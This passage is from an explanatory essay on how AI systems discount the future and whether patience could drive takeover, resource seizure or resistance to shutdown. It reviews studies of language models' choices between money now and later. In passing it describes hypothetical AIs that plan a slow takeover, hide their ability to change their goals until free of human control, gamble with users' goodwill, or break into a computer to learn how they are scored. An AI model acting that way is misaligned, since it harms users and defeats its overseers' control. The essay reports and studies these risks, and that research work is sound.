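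The same motive could be dangerous. If an AI was planning a slow takeover and feared that its later self would settle for a quick reward, it might start something that neither it nor people could stop. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI might also limit its later self's intelligence, resources or information so that it sticks to the plan.

An AI that could rewrite its own preferences could solve this more simply by locking in, on Monday, the weights it currently gives to every later date. On Tuesday, Wednesday would then count for two thirds as much as Tuesday instead of half, so the AI would wait for the 30. After 99 days, the next day would count for 99% as much as the present one, and after ten years for more than 99.9%. An agent that began by halving the value of anything a day away would therefore become extremely patient by keeping its original weights.

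Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI might not do this, at least at first. Its developers might have prevented it from changing its goals, or the change might conflict with another of its goals. It might also hide the ability until it was free of human control. They suggest that it might not even want to take the few nanoseconds needed, because distant resources are constantly moving out of reach. That last reason looks weak, since by Ord's estimate the AI would lose less than one part in 10²⁵ of the reachable galaxies in a few nanoseconds.

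An AI might also change its own preferences to influence others. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that this could help it make promises or resist blackmail, if others could at least partly observe its preferences.

It isn't clear how likely an AI is to have inconsistent preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AI's preferences emerged unpredictably, they would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But counting the possible discounting rules doesn't show which ones training would produce, just as counting reward functions doesn't show which goals would result. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a constant γ or a fixed end date, and both are consistent. An AI that copied human preferences could more easily inherit our inconsistencies.

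Even if an AI did change its mind as a reward came closer, it might still trust its later self. The agents in Gabaix and Laibson's model change their minds because their forecasts improve with time, so they have no wish to bind their later selves.

### What do language models choose?

Most of the direct evidence comes from offering language models a choice between money now and more money later. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, for a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, and then found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

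The models' annual discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 3.8%, a model would wait a year for anything above about $104 rather than take $100 now. For 15 of the 16 models, a single rate fitted the choices well, scoring at least 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Giving the user one of 36 names made no significant difference in the six models tested this way.

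These rates may be weak evidence of what the models value. Someone whose bank pays 4% interest should take $100 now over $103 in a year, however much they care about the future. As Miller and Yampolskiy note, any agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed rate will discount money at that rate. The models' choices may just reflect normal interest rates, and they were choosing for somebody else. If the rates did reflect the models' own values, their effective horizons would be about 10 to 27 years, far too short for distant galaxies to matter to them.

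In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a payment today and a larger one later. The questionnaire estimates k, the daily discount rate in the hyperbolic formula 1/(1+kt). A lower k means more patience.

| Who answered | k per day | Delay that halves a payment's value |
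| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 40 days |

On these figures, the models are about five to eight times as patient as the control group. But if a k of 0.0016 held over a full year, a model would require at least $158 at the end of the year to give up $100 now. In *EconEvals*, models accepted about $104 to $112. The two tests used different sums and delays, and sometimes different models, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat either result as a model's true level of patience.

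Rios-Sialer and colleagues also searched for the later payment at which each of the two Qwen models, both small, would change its answer. On this test, Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018, slightly less patient than the human control group. When they told it to reason before answering, it often chose the immediate payment however large a later one they tried. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week and wrote that it could use the money for immediate needs. In another run, where it played a heroin user, it rejected $924 and accepted $925, giving almost the same explanation both times.

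They then tested 30 models, including much larger ones, on 960 investment questions each. Each question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment almost every time when it was listed second, but only about 20% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 was much more consistent, giving the same answer in 92% of pairs of questions when the order of the options was swapped.

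In some questions, the money had to be useful within one, two or five years, so only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the later payment about half the time, mostly by picking whichever option was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose the $20,000. The most capable models can therefore adopt the horizon a task requires, but we can't infer from this what horizon they would have if nobody gave them one.

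Other results on consistency are mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve closely fits GPT-4o's choices, and that such curves fit larger models better than smaller ones. The paper takes this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But its main analysis leaves out models with inconsistent choices, and a hyperbolic curve can still be steep. If k were 1 per year, a payment 1,000 years away would get a weight of only 0.1%. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), several models steered towards sadness didn't consistently choose the later payment more often as the return on waiting rose.

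Models may also be imitating people rather than expressing their own preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports one model's explanation that it had no use for money and had estimated how impatient a typical person would be. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the role-playing results of Rios-Sialer and colleagues also suggest imitation. On the standard questionnaire, both Qwen models became about 1.6 times as impatient when they played a heroin user. When the larger one reasoned before answering in this role, it chose to wait on 22 of 27 questions, and one answer gave the reason that delaying gratification might help its recovery.

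### What happens when an agent can run out of resources?

An agent can learn to value survival and resources even if nobody gives it either as a goal. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have a budget, which rises or falls as they work, and that must stop when it reaches zero. The results come from mathematics and simulated examples, not tests of language models.

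In one example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's remaining goodwill, and the user ends the conversation when it runs out. The assistant can give a moderate answer or a very detailed one:

| Answer | Good result | Bad result | Average change in goodwill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | +10 (90% chance) | −20 (10% chance) | +7 |
| Very detailed | +10 (95% chance) | −100 (5% chance) | +4.5 |

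The moderate answer is better for the user on average. But if the assistant has only 10 units of goodwill left and one answer to give, it can't lose more than 10. The moderate answer is then worth 8 to the assistant and the detailed one 9, so it takes the risk of giving the detailed one. The user bears any loss beyond that 10, much as creditors do when a company goes bankrupt.

A longer future can make the same assistant more careful. Suppose it starts with 30 units of goodwill, enough to keep the user after one bad result from a moderate answer but not from a detailed one. With one or two answers left, it does best to start with a detailed answer. With three left, the two options are equally good. With four, it does best to start with a moderate answer, because it would miss more future answers if the user left.

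This agent doesn't discount the future at all. It gambles at the user's expense because few rounds remain, not because it values later rounds less. In other situations, a longer future could instead give an agent more reason to build up its budget, possibly by taking resources from someone else.

An AI could also overreach without caring about the distant future. For example, one that wanted only a high score on today's test might break into another computer to find out how the scoring worked.

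### What has nobody tested?

No published experiment appears to have made an AI more patient, kept its abilities and its goal otherwise the same, and then measured whether it became more likely to seize resources or resist shutdown. The questionnaires measure patience but give models no opportunity to seize resources. A test in which a model resists shutdown doesn't by itself show that patience makes resistance more likely, because the model might only want to finish its present task.

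Researchers may already have a tool for such an experiment. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's internal activity while it was running, which multiplied its odds of favouring long-term answers over short-term ones by about 3.4. A stronger change made its writing worse. Researchers could apply the same change to an AI agent in a simulated company, give it chances to take resources or avoid replacement, and compare its behaviour at different levels of patience. They would have to check that the change hadn't also altered the agent's planning ability, caution or willingness to follow instructions.

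The studies here also don't compare the same model before and after training on long tasks, so they can't show whether such training makes a model care about anything beyond the task. The longest delay for a payment in their questionnaires was ten years, and a model's willingness to wait that long doesn't show how much, if at all, it cares about the year 3000.
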